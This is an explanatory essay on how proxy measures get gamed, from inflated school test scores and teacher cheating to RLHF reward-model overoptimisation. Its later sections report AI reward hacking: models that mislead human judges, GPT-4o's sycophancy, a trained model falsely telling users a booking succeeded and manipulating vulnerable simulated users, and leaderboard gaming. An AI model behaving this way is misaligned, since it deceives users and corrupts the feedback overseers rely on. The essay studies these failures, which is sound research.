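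Schools can also change who takes the test, or what state pupils are in when they take it. *Beyond Exclusion* (Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet, 2026) uses attendance records from Chile to estimate how a test changes who comes to school that day. Attendance changes ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 4, depending on pupils' grades, and the falls were among younger, low-performing pupils. In Virginia, David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that school districts put more calories in lunches on days with high-stakes tests.

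### Kentucky, Texas and Chicago

Kentucky introduced an exam system called KIRIS in the early 1990s, and schools could earn bonuses or face outside intervention depending on their results. In December 1997, the state announced gains in every content area at elementary, middle and high schools (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*).

Kentucky's KIRIS exam relied heavily on written answers, which people hoped would make it harder to game than a multiple-choice test. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron (1998), investigated how much of the improvement in scores was real. According to a later summary in *Teacher Incentives*, by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), Koretz put the gains on the state's exam at 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. Gains on another test that carried no rewards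 were much smaller.

Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains in scores much more to test preparation and familiarity with the exam than to better knowledge or skills in a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. By January 1998 a report to the state's lawmakers had proposed changes that would have made teachers wait at least two years for their promised bonuses, according to Education Week (1998). Some educators objected that this would undermine the programme's credibility.

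The most detailed comparison comes from Texas, where rapidly rising scores became known as the "Texas miracle". Pupils had to pass the state's exam, TAAS, to finish high school, and the results affected how the state judged teachers and principals. Teachers gave the exam to their own pupils, and the state published the questions afterwards.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that a sample of pupils takes every few years. NAEP is a good held-out measure because it has no consequences for schools, outsiders administer it, and it can cover more of the subject by giving each pupil only some of the questions.

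Between 1994 and 1998, Texan fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 SD for white pupils and 0.15 SD for pupils of colour, close to the national trend. On TAAS they rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 SD. The gap between Black and white pupils shrank substantially on TAAS but grew slightly on NAEP, and by 1998 it was about half as large on TAAS as on NAEP.

Texas had one real success, in fourth-grade maths. Its NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 SD between 1992 and 1996, much more than in the country as a whole, although fourth-graders' gains on TAAS over a slightly later period were larger still. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how Klein and colleagues' paper, published two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, seemed to contradict another RAND study that had praised the state's progress on NAEP. The two studies can be reconciled, because Texas could have had relatively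 good schools and made some real gains even if TAAS exaggerated its progress several times over.

Klein and colleagues don't claim to know why scores on the two tests diverged, but they think narrow preparation for TAAS is a plausible explanation, since each year's exam resembled the last and some schools hired outside contractors to help raise scores. Differences between the tests could also explain part of the gap, because a state exam follows the state's own curriculum, though Klein and colleagues question how much reading and math in Texas could differ from reading and math in the rest of the country.

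They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after TAAS. Pupils who did well on TAAS tended to do well on the other tests, but the results were very different when schools were compared.

| Pair of tests | Correlation between pupils | Correlation between school averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
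| Written-answer maths and hands-on science | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| TAAS maths and written-answer maths | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS maths and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

School averages on two tests usually agree better than individual students' scores, because luck averages out. But school averages on TAAS, which Texas used to judge schools, showed almost no agreement with those on other tests. With only 20 schools, a correlation of 0.02 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.5, and Klein and colleagues warn that these schools did not represent the state. Still, even 0.5 would be low for two maths tests taken weeks apart. One possible reason is that some schools coached much harder than others, in which case TAAS partly measured coaching. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2023) describes a family of economic models in which higher stakes make a score more informative about people's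 skill at gaming and less informative about their natural ability.

States other than Texas also had inflated scores. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob compared state exams with NAEP and found considerable inflation in several states with quite different testing systems.

Chicago gives better evidence of cause and effect because the stakes of its tests changed suddenly. Its schools had used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills for years, mainly to inform parents and teachers. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading. It also began holding back pupils in certain grades who scored too low. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, 71 elementary schools went on probation in 1996–97, and their staff were extremely worried about their jobs.

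Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, found that scores then rose sharply compared with both Chicago's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. But younger pupils did no better on a separate low-stakes state exam. His analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder on it. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, where scores often did not count, and put less effort into science and social studies.

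### A randomised trial in Kenya

Other things were changing in the American schools at the same time, which weakens these comparisons. Glewwe and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a programme in western Kenya that chose its schools at random. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers in 50 of 100 primary schools, based on pupils' results in the district's exams. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary.

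The charity had anticipated gaming. To stop teachers from pushing out weak pupils, it counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave anyone who missed the exam a low mark, 15 out of 100 in most subjects, which was below the 25 that a pupil could expect from guessing. It also gave pupils in all 100 schools a separate exam that did not count towards the prizes.

By the second year, the score that determined the prizes was 0.22 SD higher in the programme schools. About two-thirds of this came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Averaged over seven subjects, an absent pupil counted as about 13 marks and the average pupil who turned up scored 38, so each extra pupil who sat the exam added about 25 marks. Exam attendance rose by 7 pupils in every 100, which raised the school average by 0.07 × 25, or roughly 1.8 marks (0.14 SD). The other 0.08 SD came from better answers. The drop-out rate,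 which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change.

Pupils in the programme who took the district exams scored about 0.14 SD higher on them. On the charity's separate exam, the estimated effect was close to zero. That exam mostly asked pupils to fill in blanks, but the programme's pupils had a bigger advantage on its harder multiple-choice questions, as would be expected if they had learned not to leave such questions unanswered.

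Teachers were absent about 20% of the time before the programme, and the prizes did not change this. Three-quarters of the teachers said they now set more homework, but their pupils reported no more than pupils in the comparison schools did. The number of extra sessions to prepare for exams did increase. After the prizes ended, the programme schools no longer scored higher than the comparison schools on the prize formula.

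The estimates are too imprecise to show a statistically significant difference between the effects on the two exams, and moderate real gains remain possible. The programme was also explicitly temporary, which gave teachers little reason to work on improvements that take time. Glewwe and colleagues found no fall in any of the broader measures, so there was no sign of harm. They add that richer children already got this kind of exam preparation, so the programme may have made the competition for secondary school places a little fairer. Compared with the invented maths course, the Kenyan case looks much more like the third row than the fourth.

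### Pupils near the pass mark

Many systems count how many pupils pass and ignore how far each pupil is from the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three pupils are on course to score 30, 57 and 85. A teacher who raises the middle pupil's score by three marks gains the school a pass. Raising the weakest pupil's score by 20 marks, or the strongest pupil's by any amount, gains the school nothing.

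Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern among Chicago fifth-graders after the city's 1996 reform and after the introduction of No Child Left Behind in 2002. For each reform, they compared pupils who took the exam under the new rules with pupils of similar earlier achievement who had taken it before. Pupils in the middle of the achievement distribution made noteworthy gains in reading and maths. The weakest pupils did not gain, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed.

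The middle group may well have learned more, but the No Child Left Behind law gave schools little reason to help the children who were furthest behind. This problem differs from score inflation, and average scores on a second test could fail to show it. Checking for it requires looking at weak, middling and strong pupils separately.

### How to find a cheating teacher

Jacob and Levitt had the answers that Chicago's pupils gave to every question from 1993 to 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes. They looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped and then fell back, since pupils don't keep knowledge they never had. They ranked every class's gain from 0 to 1 and computed:

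(rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

A class with a gain at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next gets 0.95² + 0.95² ≈ 1.8. If the first gain came from good teaching and the pupils made average progress the next year, the figure is 0.95² + 0.5² ≈ 1.15.

The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. Someone cheating in a hurry might correct the same block of questions on many answer sheets, so Jacob and Levitt searched each class for the run of identical answers least likely to arise by chance. They also checked whether pupils' answers were unusually similar overall, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

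An honest class can have odd answers or a suspicious jump in scores. The chance of a suspicious jump barely rose as answers became odder, until it climbed steeply among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt extended the nearly flat trend from the classes with ordinary answers and treated the excess above it as cheating. They estimated that serious cheating happened in at least 4–5% of classes a year.

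This is probably an underestimate. When they altered real answer sheets to imitate a teacher who cheats crudely, by correcting six answers for half the class, their method caught fewer than 60% of cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers whose classes improved by the same amount.

In 2002 Chicago let them test the method by giving over 100 classes a new exam a few weeks after the real one, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives each group's gain since spring 2001, in points on the test's scale.

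| Classes | Reading, real exam | Reading, retest | Maths, real exam | Maths, retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Big gains and strange answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Strange answers without big gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Big gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not tested | 16.9 | not tested |

The suspected cheats lost most or all of their advantage over the city average, while the apparently good teachers kept theirs. The pupils in the second row had made only about half a normal year's progress, but their scores on the real exam hid this, so nobody would have known they needed help.

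Teachers also cheated more when they had stronger incentives. Chicago's two new policies each raised the cheating rate in low-achieving classes by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1% per subject, but had no clear effect in high-achieving ones. Teachers who supervised their own pupils cheated about 50% more often. The city had not closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation during these years, so the threat alone seems to have been enough to increase cheating.

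### Evidence that accountability helps

*Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes the "strong" version of the idea that high stakes cause inflated test scores. It revisits the work of John Jacob Cannell, a physician who wondered in 1987 why pupils in West Virginia kept scoring above the national average. Nearly every state was reporting above-average scores. Many of the tests in Cannell's report had no stakes, so the article attributes the inflation to lax security.

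Lax security clearly contributes to score inflation, as Chicago shows, but it can't fully explain it. In Kenya, outside monitors supervised the exams and there was little sign of cheating, yet the gains were still concentrated on what earned prizes. It seems that inflation can happen without high stakes, and that high stakes make it more likely.

A more important objection is that pupils sometimes do better on the held-out test too. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) used NAEP scores to study No Child Left Behind. They compared score changes in states that already had similar accountability policies, where the law should have changed less, with those in other states. By 2007, the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 SD, with gains for both weak and strong pupils. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved somewhat, especially among low achievers, but fourth-grade reading scores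 did not.

This is good evidence that pupils learned more maths, because schools had no reason to coach them for NAEP. It doesn't show what happened to subjects that the law neglected, and it depends on the assumption that the two groups of states would otherwise have followed their earlier trends. Jacob co-wrote both this study and the Chicago work on cheating. Their findings are compatible, because a policy can cause a large rise in a state's exam scores that only partly reflects learning.

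The best experimental evidence on this side comes from India. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman (2011) ran a trial in rural government schools in Andhra Pradesh. In 100 schools, teachers could earn individual bonuses for better test scores, in another 100 they could earn group bonuses as a school, and in a further 100 there were no bonuses. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did better on questions in unfamiliar formats that tested understanding, and in science and social studies, which earned no bonuses.

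As in Kenya, teacher absence did not fall and exam preparation increased. Glewwe and colleagues note that some of the unfamiliar questions were multiple-choice, so exam technique might explain part of the wider improvement. They also suggest that rewards for a whole school may encourage low-effort tricks, while stronger individual rewards make real effort worthwhile. Muralidharan's later results offer some support for this. Over the full five years, pupils under individual bonuses were ahead by 0.54 SD in maths and by 0.52 SD in science, although science scores earned no bonus. The effects of group bonuses were smaller and mostly became statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exam technique alone is a hard way to explain such a lasting advantage in science.

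All these studies still use one test to check another. David Deming and colleagues (2016) instead followed pupils from Texan high schools of the 1990s into adult life, which is much closer to what people want from schools. They found that the effect of pressure depended on which rating a school was at risk of missing:

- In schools at risk of the rating "Low-Performing", pupils scored higher on the state's exam. They were later more likely to go to college and complete a four-year degree, and they earned about 1% more at age 25.
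- In schools that were close to earning the better rating "Recognized", pupils gained nothing on average. Low-scoring pupils were less likely to finish college and earned less.

The likely explanation is that weak schools raised their pass rates by teaching struggling pupils more maths, while better schools more often moved such pupils into special education, which exempted them from the count. The same state exam, under the same rules, therefore helped some children and harmed others. This makes it hard to defend a general claim that test-based accountability works or that it doesn't. Whether it works probably depends on whether teaching is the easiest way for a given school to reach the next rating.

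### Repairs

The simplest fix is to make the questions less predictable. If each year's exam tested 20 of the 100 skills, chosen at random, a school could raise its expected score only by raising mastery of the whole course. Klein and colleagues suggest computer-based tests that draw on banks of thousands of questions. However, random selection would make scores noisier. A pupil who has mastered exactly half the course would average 50% on such exams, but the choice of skills would typically move the score by about 10 points either way. A longer exam would reduce this variation but take up more teaching time. Exam boards also need to reuse formats and some questions to tell whether this year's exam was as hard as last year's.

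Klein and colleagues also recommend audit tests, occasional external tests to check whether gains are real. NAEP already does this for states, but it produces no results for individual schools or pupils. An audit has to cover the same subject as the main exam without sharing its predictable features, and pupils have to take it seriously, which they may not do if it doesn't count. Klein and colleagues reply that low effort should matter little for trends as long as it is the same every year. A more awkward problem is that the audit stops being a held-out measure if a state punishes schools whose audit scores lag behind, as a user survey does when its answers feed into a platform's ranking.

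A state could limit gaming by using one exam for decisions about pupils and judging schools by another, which outsiders would give to a sample of pupils. Teachers would then have less reason to inflate scores on the first exam, though they would still have reason to game the second if its questions became predictable.

Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal (2012) proposed a scheme called pay for percentile. It compares each pupil with pupils in other schools who had similar scores the year before, and pays teachers according to how many of those rivals their pupils beat. Only the order of the scores matters, so this year's exam doesn't have to be comparable with last year's. Exam writers can change the questions and format completely, which makes coaching much less useful. Because every pupil has rivals at a similar level, teachers have a reason to help the weakest and strongest pupils as well as those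 near a pass mark.

The scheme doesn't stop cheating, since teachers can still beat rivals by correcting pupils' answer sheets. It is also hard to explain to teachers. In a large trial in Tanzania, Isaac Mbiti, Mauricio Romero and Youdi Schipper compared it with a simpler scheme that paid bonuses for each pupil who passed one of several levels. Both schemes raised scores among pupils of all starting levels, but the simpler one was more cost-effective. Having several pass marks may have solved much of the problem that a single pass mark creates.

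Schools can also be judged by inspection. England's school inspectors visit at short notice, watch lessons and publish a report. Iftikhar Hussain (2015) studied primary schools that failed an inspection and found that their pupils' test scores then rose, with no sign that the schools had gamed the tests. Inspectors can notice a neglected history course or a class that does nothing but practice papers, neither of which appears in a maths score. But visits are expensive and infrequent, inspectors disagree with each other, and a school can behave differently on the day of a visit. Glewwe and colleagues allowed for this last problem in Kenya by giving more weight to whether teachers were at school than to whether they were in class, because a teacher in the staff room could see an observer coming and go to the classroom.

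## Chatbots trained on human approval

A newly trained language model predicts how a text is likely to continue. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because questions often come in lists. Companies turn such a model into a useful chatbot partly by training it on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF can train a model for qualities that no ordinary program can check, such as whether an explanation is clear.

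The standard version has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The company collects many thousands of these comparisons.
2. Developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

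The difference between two scores is usually a prediction about what people would choose:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If A leads by one point, the chance is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's recorded choices as well as possible.

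Developers use a reward model because people are slow. A person might need a minute to compare two answers, and training can use millions of verdicts. The reward model gives each verdict in a fraction of a second, which makes the oracle much more available. The quality of its verdicts depends on two separate things going right.

### Approval and the model of approval

Developers presumably want answers that benefit readers. Approval is a proxy for that benefit, and the reward model's score is a proxy for approval.

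Human approval fails as a measure of quality when people can't tell a good output from a bad one. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recalls an early experiment in which people trained a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover in front of the ball, which fooled the human observer. Text can also fool people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge either short programs or answers to questions about a long passage. RLHF made people more likely to think the outputs were correct, but it didn't make the outputs correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 18% for the programs and 24% for the reading questions.

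The reward model can also fail when people's judgements are fine. Suppose that longer answers were always better in the comparisons it learned from, because the short ones left things out. The reward model may then give its highest scores to rambling five-page answers that readers would hate. More comparisons can correct this mistake, because people would mark the rambling answers down, but they wouldn't help in the claw example, because the people making them would be fooled again.

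### The over-optimisation curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first careful measurement of what happens as a chatbot is optimised more and more strongly for a reward model's score. Using human judges would have required a huge number of comparisons, so the experiment used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. Gao and colleagues had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained much smaller reward models on most of the labels, optimised a chatbot against the small models, and tracked the large model's score. The experiment therefore measures how well a reward model stands in for approval. Its main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it doesn't test whether approval stands in for benefit.

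They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method had moved the chatbot from its starting point. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier an answer has become, averaged over the answers the new system gives. If every answer it gives is 100 times likelier than before, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9.

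With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the true score:

- best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β measures how quickly the benefit wears off. The table uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence (*d*²) | Change in true score |
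| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.875 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 56.25 | 1.875 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 144 | −2.4 |

The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 5 and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β = 10. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout the table, so a developer who looked only at that score would see steady progress.

These constants are only illustrative, since reaching *d* = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, where *d* is about 3.2. If β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, or the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the rest, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

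For reinforcement learning, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4. The true score then peaks at about 1.8 when *d* is 4.5, and the gain is gone when *d* reaches about 12. The decline is proportionally slower than for best-of-n, because the gain always disappears at 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice. The formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the curve's shape. A high score is partly luck, so selecting high-scoring answers partly selects for the reward model's random errors. If quality and error both follow a bell curve and vary equally, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. This effect alone would never make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the comparisons, such as the rambling five-page ones, for which the reward model's scores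 are a poor guide to quality.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models predicted hardly better than chance. Penalising the chatbot for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution, worked no better than stopping early. Collecting fresh comparisons as the chatbot changes should work better. By their formula, covering the same distance in *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β*d* log *k* to the true score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 4.3, but this assumes each new reward model is as good as the first, and they did not test it.

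In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise posts and had people judge the results. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, although the reward model predicted that they would like the heavily optimised ones most.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

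Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). Their argument starts with how slowly extremes grow as a sample gets larger. The tallest of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the tallest of 10,000 only about 3.9. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and, in their simplified model, gives no information about any others. The chatbot can therefore do no better than find the best of those answers, and the gain from this grows roughly as the square root of log M. Doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons.

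Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. The rule fitted well, but so did plain log M in many of the tests. Both imply that returns diminish steeply and that a company that collects much more data should optimise its chatbot only a little harder. Nobody has yet tested the rule on human preferences.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

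Commercial chatbots usually learn from several reward signals at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to agree with or flatter its users too much.

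OpenAI had run several checks before the launch:

- Its automatic tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.
- No test measured sycophancy specifically, though staff had discussed the risk.

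OpenAI followed the users' preference and launched the new version, finishing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The company says sycophancy increased because the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check. As with the weights in a social media feed, a small change in the balance between signals can rank a flattering answer above a candid one, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

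OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part", so the thumbs-up signal is a plausible cause but not an established one. The A/B test is easier to judge, because it was not a held-out measure. OpenAI says such tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers, and how much people use the model. The new model had been trained partly on those same clicks, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the update helped people. The expert testers were the closest thing to an independent check, and OpenAI overruled them because their impressions were subjective.

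In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI adds that it will test for sycophancy before launches and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.

### Do people prefer flattery that harms them?

Other chatbots are sycophantic too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models, including a version of GPT-4o from before the April update, and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to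 a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit community had decided that the user was in the wrong. However, the models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have given about 50%, and the set included no disputes in which the community had sided with the user. The comparison with human advice on open-ended questions is therefore better evidence of a bias towards agreement.

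Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which most Reddit users thought they were wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| Effect of the flattering version, compared with the other | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
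| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |

In the experiment with imagined disputes, people gave higher ratings to the answer that left them more convinced of a view most outsiders thought mistaken. This is fairly direct evidence that approval and benefit can move in opposite directions.

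The experiment with real conflicts is harder to interpret. The researchers told the other chatbot to treat people's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may have come from its harsh criticism rather than from the first chatbot's flattery. They also deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Both experiments measured what people said they would do, minutes after reading the answers.

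People rated a chatbot that condemned them only slightly below one that took their side, so users seem to tolerate disagreement quite well. But training can exaggerate a small preference if it is consistent, because the flattering answer gets the higher reward whenever two answers are otherwise equally good.

In the final version, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people and the same main result. They put the models' excess endorsement at 49%.

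Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have little incentive to fix the problem, since flattery brings people back. OpenAI's quick rollback suggests that public embarrassment gives them some incentive, at least when the flattery is obvious. The study's results are a more serious problem for OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction. Counting return visits might show that a social media feed is mediocre, but people said they were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot. They also called it objective and fair about as often as the critical one, and people who don't know they have been flattered may stay satisfied for a long time.

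Before the GPT-4o episode, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model on the reactions of simulated users, played by other language models. The model learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed, and to encourage people with addictions to relapse if they seemed to want permission.

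When only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. An average over all users would have shown almost nothing wrong. Extra safety training and filtering by another model sometimes helped, but in other cases the manipulation became subtler. The experiment shows that this sort of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice, because the researchers built simulated users who would reward it.

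### Goblins

A reward can also favour something nobody was thinking about. In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

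The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most mentions of goblins came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then examined the reward it had used to train the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem.

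The likely explanation is that playful answers deserved a high score for being nerdy, some of them happened to mention goblins, and the reward did not separate the playfulness from the goblins. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins increased by almost the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also used some of the model's answers as examples for later training, so the habit could pass from one model to the next. Its data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

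OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company gave its coding tool a written instruction instead. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction was never to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

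This case did little harm, but it shows how a flawed reward for one small feature can affect the whole product. It was also unusually easy to diagnose, because anyone could count uses of the word "goblin". A reward that favoured a slightly overconfident tone would have been harder to diagnose, because there would have been no specific word to search for.

### Voting leaderboards

Companies also use human approval to compare their chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of votes into a score for each model, using much the same formula as a reward model. A high ranking brings publicity and customers, so companies have a strong reason to raise their scores.

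*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, accuses the site of letting a few large companies do this unfairly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies. They made three main claims:

- Some companies could test many private versions of a model and release only the best. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4.
- Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights shared about 30%.
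- That data is valuable. Adding it to a model's training roughly doubled the model's win rate on a benchmark that resembles the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, without improving its results on a general knowledge exam.

Private testing is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and it can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error of about 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high, which implies that the model would win 53% of votes against an equally good opponent. The researchers tested this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, and the scores differed by 17 points.

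LMArena replied that its testing policy was public and open to everyone, and that private tests help companies find out what people like. It publishes scores only for models that companies release, and it keeps collecting votes after the release, so any early advantage from luck should shrink. It compared the complaint to saying that basketball's best shooter looks good only because he is the best of many players. It also pointed out that a language model, not human voters, had judged the answers on the benchmark where the win rate doubled.

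The reply is convincing about luck. If 27 versions really differ, the company that picks the best one has found a better model by the site's standard. But that standard is votes, and fresh votes can't correct the ranking of a model whose main strength is winning votes. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which reached second place. The publicly downloadable version later came 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

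The site has also tried to improve the oracle. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings and bullet points, so since 2024 the site has published scores that adjust statistically for length and formatting. When it first did this, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment removes only the biases that someone has thought to measure, and there is no similarly simple way to adjust for an answer's charm.

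### What approval training gets right

Despite these problems, approval training is a large part of why people find chatbots useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI compared GPT-3 with versions they had trained on human demonstrations and comparisons. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original, which had 175 billion.

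By itself, this shows only that training on approval raises approval. But the trained models also made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the user's text. They did worse on some standard language tests, though changes to the training reversed most of the decline. These results fit the early part of Gao and colleagues' curve, where the reward model's score and the true score rise together.

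Some developers want to rely on users more. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the Alibaba group that builds the Qwen models, calls users "the most faithful verifiers" because they know what they wanted. It still rejects the usual reward model, on the grounds that a chatbot would learn to exploit the gap between the model's scores and people's real wishes. The team instead trained a coding assistant on what users said as they worked.

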